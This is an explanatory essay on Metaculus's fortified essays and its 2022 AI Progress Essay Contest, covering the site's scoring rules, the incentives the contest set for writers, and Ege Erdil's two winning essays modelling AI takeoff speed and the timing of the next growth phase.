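# Forecast essays and fortified essay contests about AI on Metaculus

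## What is a fortified essay, and why did Metaculus ask for them?

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the chances of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Metaculus calls an essay "fortified" if it includes such estimates and builds its argument on them. It began publishing fortified essays in the autumn of 2021, the same year it started an online magazine called the Metaculus Journal. In 2022 it held a contest for fortified essays about the future of artificial intelligence (AI).

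The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015, according to the *Metaculus* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and argument to do the most good). Like a betting market, Metaculus combines many people's guesses into one number, but forecasters don't buy shares or stake money, according to Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth*. They compete for rankings, medals and occasional cash prizes.

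### From a question to a score

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them until, ideally, two strangers would agree on whether the event had happened. In its *FAQ*, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too ambiguous and suggests asking about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. But that score isn't really what a person worried about collapse wanted to know. Nearly every question about advanced AI has the same problem.

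Forecasters on Metaculus enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible answers for a question about a date or quantity. They can change their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus combines each person's latest forecast into a community prediction by giving newer forecasts more weight and taking the weighted median, the value with half the weight on either side. If three people enter 20%, 60% and 80% at about the same time, the community prediction is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't sway other forecasters.

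At the time of the AI contest, Metaculus also computed a "Metaculus Prediction". Metaculus said this gave more weight to people with good track records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for human caution. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the plain community prediction, with a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

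Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, which means settling it by its written criteria. They liken the criteria to a legal contract and follow the text, even where it differs from what people had in mind. When the facts remain unclear, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. Since April 2023 they have also been able to annul a question whose wording didn't cover what happened. Nobody receives a score in either case.

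The scoring needs some care, because an obvious rule goes wrong. Suppose Metaculus simply paid each forecaster the probability she had given to the actual outcome. Metaculus, in its *Scores FAQ*, works through the case of a fair die. A forecaster who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% would average 0.72 by entering 17%, but 0.80 by entering 5%. The rule would pay her to exaggerate. Metaculus therefore bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes the probability of an event is $q$ and enters $p$, her expected score is

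$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p=q$. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she believes. On the site's current Baseline score, where a forecast of 50% earns zero, someone who believes 80% expects +28 from entering 80% and only +21 from entering 90%. In 2022 users collected an older kind of score, Metaculus points, which was also proper and also came from the logarithm.

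A forecaster's score doesn't depend on their reasoning. Two people who enter 80% on the same question at the same moment and never change it earn the same score, even if one read for a month and the other copied the community prediction.

### What the AI questions ask

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. This definition is too vague to resolve a forecasting question, so each Metaculus question sets its own test. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when an AI system would first pass a set of four tests. The question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the tests in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The system must pass a Turing test (a judge who converses with it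 cannot tell it from a person), score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, do well on the Winograd Challenge, a set of language puzzles, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single unified system must do all this without excessive training data. Alexander noted that this is an easier problem than full human-level intelligence.

Metaculus also runs a question with a stricter test, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In early 2025 its community prediction was April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. An essay that cites "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" has to specify which of the two questions the forecast comes from.

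Metaculus's contest page defined transformative AI by its consequences, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could pass all four of Anthony's tests without changing the economy much, and a collection of narrower systems might transform the economy even if none of them could play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. The contest essay *Hyperbolic takeoff*, published on Metaculus, describes a dispute between people who expect a slow takeoff, with fairly gradual development, and people who expect a fast one, in which an AI that reaches general intelligence quickly increases its own abilities and changes the world within a very short time. Other writers define takeoff speed by the effect on economic growth, which can lead them to classify the same course of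 events differently.

An outside view is a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before, with little attention to the details of the case. For example, someone could forecast whether a company will deliver a robot on the promised date by counting how many promised robots have arrived on time, instead of studying the company's plans. For transformative AI, the hard part is deciding what counts as similar, since there have been only one or two such transitions in history.

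Scoring does little to hold forecasters accountable on questions like these. Metaculus averages a score over a question's whole scheduled length and counts zero for any time left after an early resolution. This rule stops people from gaming questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. Anthony's question opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200. If the event came in January 2029, only nine of the 180 years would count. Under the current rules, even a forecaster who held the best possible Baseline score for this type of question, +183, for all nine years would finish with about +9. So on the most important AI questions, readers wait years for a tiny score and meanwhile have to judge the forecasts by the reasons behind them.

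### Why Metaculus wanted essays

In the help page for its *AI Progress Essay Contest*, Metaculus explained why it wanted forecasters to write down their reasoning. Readers often cannot tell from a probability alone what pushes it up or down, or what anyone should do about it. Forecasters sometimes supplied this information in comments, which Metaculus valued but did not directly reward. An essay would put the forecasts into a larger context and help decision-makers see how much weight to give them.

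Metaculus had made this argument before 2022, at more length, for a contest on nuclear war. *Competition for fortified essays on nuclear risk* (2021), which Michael Aird of the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote with Metaculus, begins by reporting that 151 users had made 3,503 forecasts on 113 questions. Rethink Priorities wanted to use these forecasts in decisions about funding, research and policy. According to the announcement, comments explaining such forecasts were uncommon and rarely went into depth. Aird and Metaculus also asked for "high reasoning transparency", meaning that a reader can see what a conclusion rests on, how sure the author is and how to check it.

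Aird and Metaculus also complained that most writing on nuclear risk leaves its predictions "too unclear to act on or falsify". This seems the more interesting part of their argument. Many people write about the causes and consequences of AI without help from a forecasting site, but few of them commit to a date and a probability.

The complaint about comments is less convincing as a reason for essays in particular, because Metaculus could have rewarded comments instead, as it later did. Since late 2023 it has given medals for insightful comments, and it now also picks six top comments a week, partly by counting the readers who report that a comment changed their mind. Essays do have an advantage in combining several questions into a single picture, which a comment under one question does badly.

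Metaculus has defined fortified essays in two slightly different ways. For contest entrants, it described them as including quantified forecasts and resting on "arguments that are developed from forecasting questions", so the forecasts serve as premises. In its general FAQ, the forecasts are ones "which are justified in the essay", so they serve as conclusions. The difference matters when checking an essay, because a writer who takes the community prediction as a premise inherits its errors and can blame the community if it fails, while a writer who argues for her own number is solely responsible for it.

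The rules for paid essayists and contest entrants also differed. When Metaculus advertised for paid essayists in October 2021, it required them to write original forecast questions and predict on them publicly. Contest entrants only had to include at least three forecasts from a list of existing questions. Metaculus scores only the predictions people enter on a question's own page, so a probability that appears only in an essay cannot lower its author's score.

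The essays appeared as notebooks, which are Metaculus pages for long texts. Writers compose the text in the site's editor or paste it in from another program, then submit it to moderators for approval. They can embed questions in the text, so that readers see each forecast next to the paragraph that relies on it and can follow the link to read the resolution criteria or enter their own forecast. The community prediction keeps changing after the essay is published, but the argument does not.

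### One forecast, with and without its reasons

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) once showed a median forecast of 19 April 2027 from 1,674 people, with a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026 and a quarter after 5 June 2030. At another time the median was 17 October 2027, and in February 2021 it was 2036. These figures show that the median forecast moved by about nine years, but they don't show why it moved.

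Suppose two essayists both accept the 75% chance, implied by the upper quartile, that the system arrives by 5 June 2030. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

One essayist thinks that everything depends on computer chips. She gives an 80% chance that no war or embargo interrupts the supply of advanced chips before 2029. If the supply holds, she puts the chance of weakly general AI by June 2030 at 85%, and if it fails, at 35%. Her total is

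$$0.80\times0.85+0.20\times0.35=0.75.$$

She concludes that governments should treat chip supply as the main way to influence the pace of AI, and she commits to lowering her forecast to 35% if a blockade begins.

The other essayist thinks that the technology is nearly there and that the open question is whether anyone will bother to run the four tests on a single system. He gives an 80% chance that somebody organises a suitable Turing test in time. If so, he puts the chance at 90%, and if not, at 15%:

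$$0.80\times0.90+0.20\times0.15=0.75.$$

He concludes that the date gives little information about the economy and that nobody should plan around it. A blockade would hardly change his forecast, but an announcement that a well-funded Turing test would be held would raise it to 90%.

These two people would enter the same number on the question page and earn the same score, although they disagree about the causes, what to do and which news matters. A critic who has read their essays can dispute the 80% or the 35% separately, and can check in 2029 which condition held.

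The question page has since gained a partial substitute, a list of "key factors" that users vote on. It names possible causes but doesn't argue for them. On Anthony's question, a Chinese war against Taiwan had 27 votes and was labelled as bringing weakly general AI *earlier*, but the list doesn't explain why a war over the island that makes most of the world's advanced chips would speed up AI. An AI's enrolment at an arts university in Vienna, evidently a joke, had 22 votes. Export controls on chips and delays to power grids, which look like serious considerations, had none.

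The two imaginary essayists show the format at its best. A real writer could meet the rules with much less, for instance by adding three links to an essay that would read the same without them. So it is an open question whether fortified essays about AI made their authors' reasoning easier to check, both for readers at the time and for someone who returns years later knowing the outcomes.

The contest's writers, forecasters, readers and funders might already have shared many assumptions, and the essays might mainly have repeated those assumptions with probabilities attached. Metaculus itself cautions that a crowd's errors cancel out only if the group as a whole does not lean in one direction. It promised contest entrants that it would share their essays with a global community "focused on risks posed by AI". By August 2022 it had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation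 with close ties to effective altruism, and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

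## How did the AI Progress Essay Contest work, and what did it reward?

Metaculus accepted essays for the contest from 8 February to 16 April 2022 and offered $6,500 for the best five: $2,250, $1,750, $1,250, $750 and $500. The money came from a $50,000 tournament that Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes. The other $43,500 was for accurate forecasts: $7,000 for about 30 short-term questions, $9,000 for about 30 medium-term ones, $7,500 for about 30 long-term ones, and $20,000 for the five people who did best across all three rounds. Metaculus called the essay award the Dreyfus Prize, presumably after Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades arguing that AI researchers promised too much.

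### Rules, judges and topics

Each essay had to include at least three forecasts, with links to the Metaculus questions they came from. Metaculus listed 78 questions for the contest, suggested a length of 700 to 2,000 words, and allowed up to 3,000. *Competition for fortified essays on nuclear risk* had set the same minimum of three forecasts a few months earlier, with $1,000 in total prizes. Writers in the AI contest couldn't edit an essay after submitting it, which helps anyone checking the essays years later, because writers couldn't quietly correct a forecast that had started to look bad.

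Three judges marked the essays, giving two thirds of the mark for quality and one third for relevance. Metaculus's contest page shows the judges' portraits without their names, but the image files are named "jack", "owain" and "tamay". Owain is probably Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, since Metaculus lists him as an adviser to the parent tournament.

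The judges read the essays without the authors' names, which made it harder to favour well-known writers. But this also hid each forecaster's past scores on Metaculus, which are some of the best evidence about whether to trust their probabilities. The judges had to decide from the text alone whether a confident number came from someone who is usually right.

Metaculus suggested seven topics, which the announcement of the contest on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, also set out. Several concerned the technical causes of progress:

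- whether more computing power will be enough to reach human-level performance in areas such as language and vision, and when;
- how much algorithms improved over the past decade, and how much they will improve in the next;
- whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is sufficient for transformative AI, and if not, how many new insights are missing;
- what would happen to the field if Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, stalled.

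Another topic was what share of AI research will go to safety, and whether safety researchers will have much influence on how people build and deploy AI systems. Metaculus also asked when AI automation would make up a given share of the US economy. The LessWrong announcement named thresholds of 5%, 25%, 50% and 95% of GDP, while the contest page used the phrase "negligible fraction", which was probably too vague for Metaculus's moderators to accept in a forecasting question.

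The remaining topic seems the best suited to a fortified essay. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a series of conversations between people who disagreed about those risks. Metaculus asked writers to translate the disagreements into predictions. Suppose one side's view implies a 40% chance of some event within two years, and the other's implies 10%. A reader who is undecided between them should become 80% confident in the first side if the event happens, because $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$, and 40% confident if it doesn't. A writer who found a few such events could therefore tell readers in advance how to change their minds. Such events are hard to find because people who disagree about the 2040s often expect similar things next year.

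The topics were only suggestions. None of the five winning essays directly answers one of them, although the two about economic growth come close to the question about GDP. The judges must therefore have interpreted relevance fairly broadly.

### Who entered and who won

After the deadline, Metaculus announced that it had received over 20 entries and named five winning essays by four authors. Ege Erdil won for two essays on economic growth. The other winners were Marius Hobbhahn, for an essay on the speed of takeoff; a user called AABoyles, for one on whether AI progress had surprised Metaculus forecasters; and a user called steven0461, for one on futures without transformative AI by 2050. Metaculus didn't announce the ranking, so Erdil could have earned anything from $1,250 to $4,000 in total.

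If "over 20" means fewer than 25, at least one entry in five won a prize, so a prize is limited evidence of an essay's quality. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six winning essays on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and received 135 submissions, of which fewer than one in twenty could win. Its prize money came to about $1,670 per submission, compared with at most about $310 for Metaculus.

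The small prizes may not fully explain why so few people entered. Another contest for written forecasts, the Impactful Forecasting Prize, ran from 4 February to 11 March 2022 and did worse. According to *Impactful Forecasting Prize Results and Reflections* (2022), its organisers hoped for 100 submissions from 25 people and got 13 from eight. They thought they had sought publicity too late and that the war in Ukraine had distracted forecasters. They also suspected that people either spent a lot of time on an entry to have a good chance of winning or didn't enter at all. Metaculus kept its contest open about twice as long, but the war began two weeks after it opened.

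### Exaggeration cost the writer nothing

Metaculus decided the essay prizes soon after the contest, before the essays' long-range forecasts could be checked, so the prizes did not reward accuracy. This differed from the site's usual practice of scoring forecasts with rules designed to make people state the probability they believe.

Suppose a writer believes that some dramatic development in AI has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and suspects that an essay saying 30% would make a stronger impression. On the question page, where a logarithmic score applies, her expected scores for the two answers are

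$$0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9\approx-0.33$$

for saying 10%, and

$$0.1\ln 0.3+0.9\ln 0.7\approx-0.44$$

for saying 30%. A score closer to zero is better, so the exaggeration costs her about 0.12. Saying 60% would bring her expected score down to −0.88. In the essay contest, her expected winnings depended on her chance of taking each place, and that chance depended on the judges' opinion in 2022. She could write 30%, or 60%, and what happened by 2030 would make no difference to her prize.

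She did have other reasons to choose her number carefully. A judge who knows the subject may ask why it is three times the community prediction in the embedded question, and a poor answer would lower her mark for quality. If the essay is published under her name, she may also care how it looks in 2030. These pressures work differently from a score, because the judges can only compare her number with their own beliefs and with her argument. Her incentive is therefore to please the judges, which need not mean making an alarming forecast. If they believe 30%, her safest number is 30%, but if they believe 2%, she does better to play the danger down.

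The organisers of the Impactful Forecasting Prize noticed a related problem in their own rules. They had planned to rank submissions mostly by how far each one moved the judge's forecast. While judging, they realised that this rewarded "a one-sided writeup", since a writer who admits the best objection to her own case moves the judge less. They replaced the rule with three criteria of about equal weight:

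- how far the judge's forecast had moved, adjusted for how firmly the judge had held it;
- how much firmer the forecast had become, even if it had barely moved;
- how useful the research would be to later forecasters.

The top prize, $1,500, went to an analysis of genetic engineering and intelligence that moved the judge, Eli Lifland, only from 56% to 50% but left him much more settled on his forecast. A submission on the cost of carbon capture moved his median from 2039 to 2055 and came third. The winner, a forecaster named Ryan, commented that the original rule had probably also discouraged people from entering. He already agreed with most of the judges' forecasts, so he hadn't felt he had much to contribute.

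Metaculus gave marks for quality and relevance, not for persuading the judges. Open Philanthropy came closer to rewarding persuasion in 2023, when it asked for new considerations that could influence its own views on AI. That makes some sense for a foundation that wants to find its own mistakes, but less for a site that wants calibrated probabilities. However, "quality" is a loose criterion, and a judge who finds an essay persuasive will tend to think it good.

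### Why use judges at all?

If the contest had paid for accuracy, it would have had to wait to award its prizes. Steven0461's essay is about what might happen if transformative AI has not arrived by 2050, so nobody can fully score it before then. At 5% interest, a first prize of $2,250 paid in 2050 was worth about $570 in 2022, and few people would write a careful essay for that amount, even if they could be sure that Metaculus would still exist to pay it.

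Even the parent tournament, which Metaculus designed around scoring, ran into delays. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed its forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned them in 2019. The questions looked ahead six months to more than six years, a far shorter horizon than that of the questions the essayists cared about most. By June 2023, a month after the tournament's official end, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Most of the rest did not help show who had been right.

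Judges can also reward good reasoning, which accuracy scores don't measure. When a contest pays cash prizes to the leaders, forecasters have a reason to keep their reasoning private. Someone who finds a strong argument for moving a forecast from 20% to 40% gains most by entering 40% and keeping quiet. If she explains herself, her rivals copy the number and her lead shrinks. The announcement of the Impactful Forecasting Prize warns that, for people who share good reasoning in public, "the incentives are usually against you". Metaculus created this incentive by offering $43,500 for accuracy on AI questions, even though it wanted forecasters to explain their views on AI. The $6,500 for essays partly offset it. I think this is the strongest argument for the essay prize, and it doesn't depend on how long the questions take to resolve.

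Prizes for accuracy can also tempt forecasters to exaggerate if only the leaders win them. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 50% chance, and there is one prize for the best score. If all ten enter 50%, they tie and each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them enters 90% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is half the time. The scoring rule is still proper, since entering 50% maximizes her expected points, but it doesn't maximize her expected winnings. The effect weakens over many questions, because bold guesses that fail cancel those that succeed. Still, the parent tournament paid only the top five in each category, so someone in tenth place had little to lose by gambling.

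It is also unclear whether the prize money made the forecasts much more accurate. On the scale Prieto used, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all the allowed answers scores zero. Metaculus's combined forecast averaged 0.701 on the tournament's questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's resolved questions about dates and quantities. It beat the even spread on about 70% of the tournament's questions. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that they attracted fewer or less careful forecasts, but his data can't show which explanation is right.

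Metaculus could have combined the two approaches by holding back part of each essay prize until some of the linked questions resolved. If the writer who believes 10% could raise her chance of an average prize of $1,300 from 20% to 25% by saying 30%, the exaggeration would be worth $65 to her. A later bonus that fell by about $560 for each unit of expected logarithmic score she lost would cancel that gain. She would then no longer triple her number, but she would still round up a little, because small exaggerations barely lower a logarithmic score. Saying 12% would lower her expected score by about 0.002 units and her bonus by just over a dollar, while adding $6.50 to her expected prize if the judges' favour rose in proportion to the exaggeration.

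Such a bonus would only work for questions that resolve within a year or two, and a writer who is right about next year's benchmark results can still be wrong about 2050. Prieto found no strong evidence that the tournament's forecasts were less accurate at about two years than at under one. This is mildly encouraging, but it is very weak evidence about forecasts that run for decades.

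## How did two winning essays forecast AI's effect on economic growth?

Ege Erdil used equations short enough to redo with a calculator in both of his winning Metaculus essays. In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, he estimated how quickly economic growth would explode once AGI exists. In *Phase transitions and AGI*, he estimated how long it will be until an economic change of that size happens.

### How fast would growth accelerate after AGI?

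In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil measures AI by the value of what it can produce in a year. He calls this value $x$ and counts it in units of today's gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. In 2022, he argues, people did nearly all the work of improving AI, so progress depended on how much they spent on it. Once AI can replace human researchers, its own output goes back into improving AI, and he models the growth as

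$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r\,x^{1+B}.$$

The rate $r$ sets the overall pace, and $B$ sets how strongly growth speeds itself up. If $B$ were zero, $x$ would grow by the same percentage every year, like money in a savings account. With $B=0.5$, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever $x$ quadruples. Each doubling then takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Integrating the equation gives

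$$x(t)=\left(x(0)^{-B}-Brt\right)^{-1/B},$$

which becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

$$t_s=\frac{x(0)^{-B}}{Br}.$$

Erdil calls $t_s$ the time to singularity. No economy can become infinite, so it makes more sense to read $t_s$ as the time until growth is too fast for the equation to apply.

Erdil takes $B\approx0.5$ from David Roodman's work for Open Philanthropy, which fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks added, to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He applies this number from human history to AI because $B$ doesn't depend on the unit of time. If history had run a thousand times faster, $r$ would be a thousand times larger and $B$ would be the same. As a rough check, he notes that the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year around 1 CE, which puts the singularity $1000/B$ years later. That is around 1001 if $B=1$ and around 2001 if $B=0.5$. The second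 date has also passed without a singularity, but random shocks could explain a delay of a few decades.

Erdil calls $r$ "the slippery part". He puts revenue from AI at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment in AI at $100 billion in 2021. With GWP at about $100 trillion, revenue rose by 0.0001 of GWP in a year in which investment was 0.001 of GWP. Before AGI, human spending takes the place of $x$ on the right-hand side of his equation, so

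$$r\approx\frac{10^{-4}}{(10^{-3})^{1.5}}=\sqrt{10}\approx3.$$

Erdil says Roodman's fit to human history is equivalent to $r\approx0.05$ in the same units, which would make AI about 60 times faster than civilisation.

If AGI had arrived in 2022 and the world had immediately devoted its entire output to improving it, so that $x(0)=1$, the time to singularity would have been $1/(0.5\times3)$ years, or eight months. The first doubling would have taken about 70 days, the next about 50 and the one after that about 36, with infinitely many doublings fitting into the eight months. Erdil took this as moderately strong evidence against a one-month takeoff if AGI comes soon.

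He admitted that setting $x(0)=1$ is "fishy". If everyone tried to spend the world's income on AI, the prices of whatever AI research needs would soar, and the money would buy far less than it seems to. He doubted that the world could devote much more than 10% to 20% of GWP to AI.

### Why does a later AGI give a faster takeoff?

For his main estimate, Erdil gave every quantity a probability distribution and drew thousands of combinations. His medians were 0.5 for $B$, 3 for $r$, about 90 times today's GWP for the size of the economy when AGI arrives ($e^{4.5}$), and 6.7% for the share of it that goes into improving AI ($e^{-2.7}$). Multiplying the last two gives $x(0)\approx6$, and

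$$t_s\approx\frac{6^{-0.5}}{0.5\times3}\approx0.27\text{ years},$$

or a little over three months. His simulation had the same median, with a quarter of the probability below one month and a quarter above one year. About half of that spread comes from not knowing how large the economy will be when AGI arrives, and most of the rest comes from $r$.

A larger economy can spend more on a new AGI, so the takeoff starts further up the curve. These are the results of keeping $B$, $r$ and the 6.7% share fixed and changing only the date:

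| Doublings of GWP before AGI | GWP compared with 2022 | $x(0)$ | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 0.07 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 0.27 | 15 months |
| 6.5 | 90 times | 6 | 3 months |
| 11 | 2,000 times | 140 | 3 weeks |

At roughly the recent pace of one doubling every 20 years, a 90-fold increase takes about 130 years. The three-month takeoff estimate therefore assumes that AGI probably arrives in the 22nd century. For someone who expects AGI in a few years, the corresponding figure is more than two years. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* gave the three-month figure without this condition. Erdil was open about the condition and reran the simulation using the Metaculus community's expectations for when AGI would arrive. The median rose to one year, with a 25% chance of less than four months and a 25% chance of more than three years.

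It is less clear that $r$ would stay the same for 130 years. Erdil estimated it from one year's revenue growth, but the argument that later means faster depends on that estimate also applying to an economy and a technology that nobody has seen.

### How much weight can the estimate of r bear?

The value of $r$ depends on what counts as AI. If we cut the industry into ten equal parts and apply Erdil's formula to one of them, revenue growth and investment both fall to a tenth. But the formula raises investment to the power 1.5, so $r$ is about 10 instead of 3, and the eight months become about two and a half. Erdil's figures include many kinds of AI software that have little to do with AGI.

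He also drew $B$ and $r$ independently, although he had used $B$ to calculate $r$. This made his reported spread too narrow, even if one accepts everything else in the model. The same revenue and investment figures give $r\approx1.6$ if $B$ is 0.4 and $r\approx6.3$ if $B$ is 0.6. With $x(0)=6$, the time to singularity is then about nine months in the first case and about one month in the second. Keeping $r$ at 3, as his simulation in effect does on average, gives five months and two months instead.

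When Erdil reposted the Metaculus essay on LessWrong, a commenter disputed one of his supporting figures, the cost of developing OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Erdil had assumed that developing a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, a multiplier he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and concluded that GPT-3 had cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The commenter replied that OpenAI didn't have $1 billion to spend on it, and recalled the company's chief executive putting the total at around $20 million. The commenter argued that a multiplier of two or three was more sensible because OpenAI had trained many tiny models to predict how a big one would perform, then trained the big one once. On that view, AI models were already earning far more than they cost.

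Erdil said he had asked numerous people about these estimates and nobody had told him they were wrong. He thought $20 million was too low once researchers' time was included. He also defended using total investment in AI, arguing that anyone working in a field benefits from what everyone else in it spends. But he agreed that his broad figures don't represent the frontier of research. He said he would have preferred a spreadsheet of the costs and revenues of all recent large models, but couldn't find one. The GPT-3 figure doesn't enter the calculation of $r$, so correcting it leaves the three months unchanged, but the exchange suggests that people knew very little about the quantity the formula requires.

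Another commenter raised Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. If 5% of the work has to run one step after another, no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster. Erdil agreed that the law applies but pointed out that his $r$ for AI is only 10 to 100 times the human value, which leaves room for such obstacles. He added that researchers can redesign their systems to avoid these limits, as they did when they replaced recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with transformers, which can process it in parallel.

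A third objection was to the Metaculus essay's premise that computer chips are scarce mainly because making them takes so much human work. A commenter noted that labour is only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil answered with a standard production function, in which output is $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$ for labour $L$ and capital $K$. Labour's share of costs is then always $\alpha$, however scarce labour becomes. With $\alpha=0.25$ and a fixed number of workers, 10,000 times as much machinery yields only 1,000 times the output, and eventually the factories can't replace their worn-out machines. Labour would then be the bottleneck while still making up a quarter of costs. The commenter accepted the point.

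### What if AI improves gradually?

So far the calculations have assumed that AGI arrives all at once. Erdil thought it more likely that AI would take over research bit by bit, and he wrote a version of the equation for that case:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r\,(f+x)^{\rho(1+B)}\,f^{(1-\rho)(1+B)}.$$

Here $f$ is human effort, and $\rho$ rises from 0 (only human effort counts) towards 1 (AI can do everything) as AI becomes able to replace people in research. With $B=0.5$, the first bracket is raised to the power $1.5\rho$, which exceeds 1 once $\rho$ exceeds two thirds. AI helps its own progress with diminishing returns until that point, after which growth accelerates by itself.

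Erdil couldn't estimate how $\rho$ would rise, so he tried a variety of plausible paths. He generally found that people would see AGI coming a year or two ahead, and that the economy would typically grow by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. He ended with three forecasts:

- 95% that AGI has a big impact on economic growth years before the singularity;
- 75% that GWP doubles within eight years before it doubles within two;
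- 50% that GWP doubles within four years before it doubles within one.

Erdil's 50% forecast uses a well-known test from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one. Erdil was evenly split because GWP doubles within 70 days of AGI in his model's eight-month scenario, so the result of the test depends on whether a four-year doubling has already taken place by then. That depends on $\rho$, and Erdil wrote that he had "arguably ignored the most interesting question", which was how to estimate this intermediate period.

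The 95% forecast is harder to interpret. In his all-at-once model, the singularity has only about a 25% chance of coming more than a year after AGI, so the forecast must rely on the gradual model and count AI that falls short of AGI. Anyone with good GWP figures could settle the other two forecasts, but this one also sets no threshold for "big" or "years".

### How long will the industrial era last?

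In *Phase transitions and AGI*, Erdil took an outside view and set aside most details of AI. He relied on economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and described history as a few long stretches of steady growth. In Erdil's rounded version, output doubled about every 100,000 years while people lived by foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming and about every 10 years under industry. The number of doublings in each phase varied much less. Erdil used 8.9 for foraging, 7.5 for farming and at least 10 so far for industry. He defined transformative AI as an AI development that sets off the next phase.

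To forecast the end of the industrial phase, he assumed that the number of doublings in a phase follows an exponential distribution. This amounts to a constant risk $\lambda$ that the phase ends, however long it has already lasted. He started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who wants to assume as little as possible about $\lambda$ in advance, which here is proportional to $1/\lambda$. The observations then multiply it as follows:

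- a foraging phase of 8.9 doublings contributes $\lambda e^{-8.9\lambda}$;
- a farming phase of 7.5 doublings contributes $\lambda e^{-7.5\lambda}$;
- an industrial phase that has survived 10 doublings contributes $e^{-10\lambda}$.

The product is proportional to $\lambda e^{-26.4\lambda}$, since $8.9+7.5+10=26.4$. For a given $\lambda$, the chance that the industrial phase lasts more than $x$ further doublings is $e^{-\lambda x}$. Averaging this over all values of $\lambda$ gives

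$$P(\text{more than }x)=\int_0^\infty 26.4^2\,\lambda e^{-26.4\lambda}e^{-\lambda x}\,d\lambda=\left(\frac{26.4}{26.4+x}\right)^2.$$

Erdil ran a simulation instead of writing down this formula, but the results agree. The median is about 11 further doublings, or some 220 years at the recent pace. The chance that the phase ends within two doublings, about 40 years, is 14%, and the chance that it ends within five, about a century, is 29%. (He later shortened his own expectations: *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median wait for US growth above 5% a year as 30 to 35 years or more.)

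Erdil didn't think ordinary growth figures should reassure anyone. He argued that new phases of growth had become visible less than half a doubling time before they arrived, so the next one might not be visible until less than a decade beforehand.

He also gave a 65% chance that, if a transition comes in the next hundred years or so, transformative AI will cause it, because he couldn't see a plausible way for any other technology then in sight to cause one. He didn't go higher because people in 1400 could hardly have guessed that industry would transform the economy, and something equally unexpected might do so again. Even if something other than AI caused the transition, he expected AGI to follow soon after.

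### How much evidence would it take to expect it soon?

Erdil's main target was a forecast known as Bio Anchors, which starts from estimates of the computing power needed to train a model comparable to the human brain. In Holden Karnofsky's summary, it gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. If gross world product doubles every 20 years from 2022, Erdil's formula gives chances of about 5%, 11% and 24% that the industrial phase ends by the same dates.

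Erdil accepted that the state of AI in 2022 looked most like what one would expect two to five doublings before a transition. But he complained that forecasters treated this as their conclusion and forgot how rare transitions are. If the starting probability of a transition within two doublings is 14%, the odds are $0.14/0.86\approx0.16$. Raising them to even odds requires a Bayes factor of about 6, meaning that the evidence would have to be about six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were further away. Erdil judged the evidence to be far weaker than this and invited readers to disagree.

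A factor of 6 isn't very high, though. Two independent pieces of evidence would reach it if each were two and a half times as likely in a world close to a transition. A factor of 2.4 would be enough to put even odds on a transition within five doublings. The calculation identifies this factor as the thing to estimate, but Erdil never estimated it for AI progress and relied on his judgement instead. His general reason for caution was that even a model as large as the human brain might do well on hard tasks without transforming the economy.

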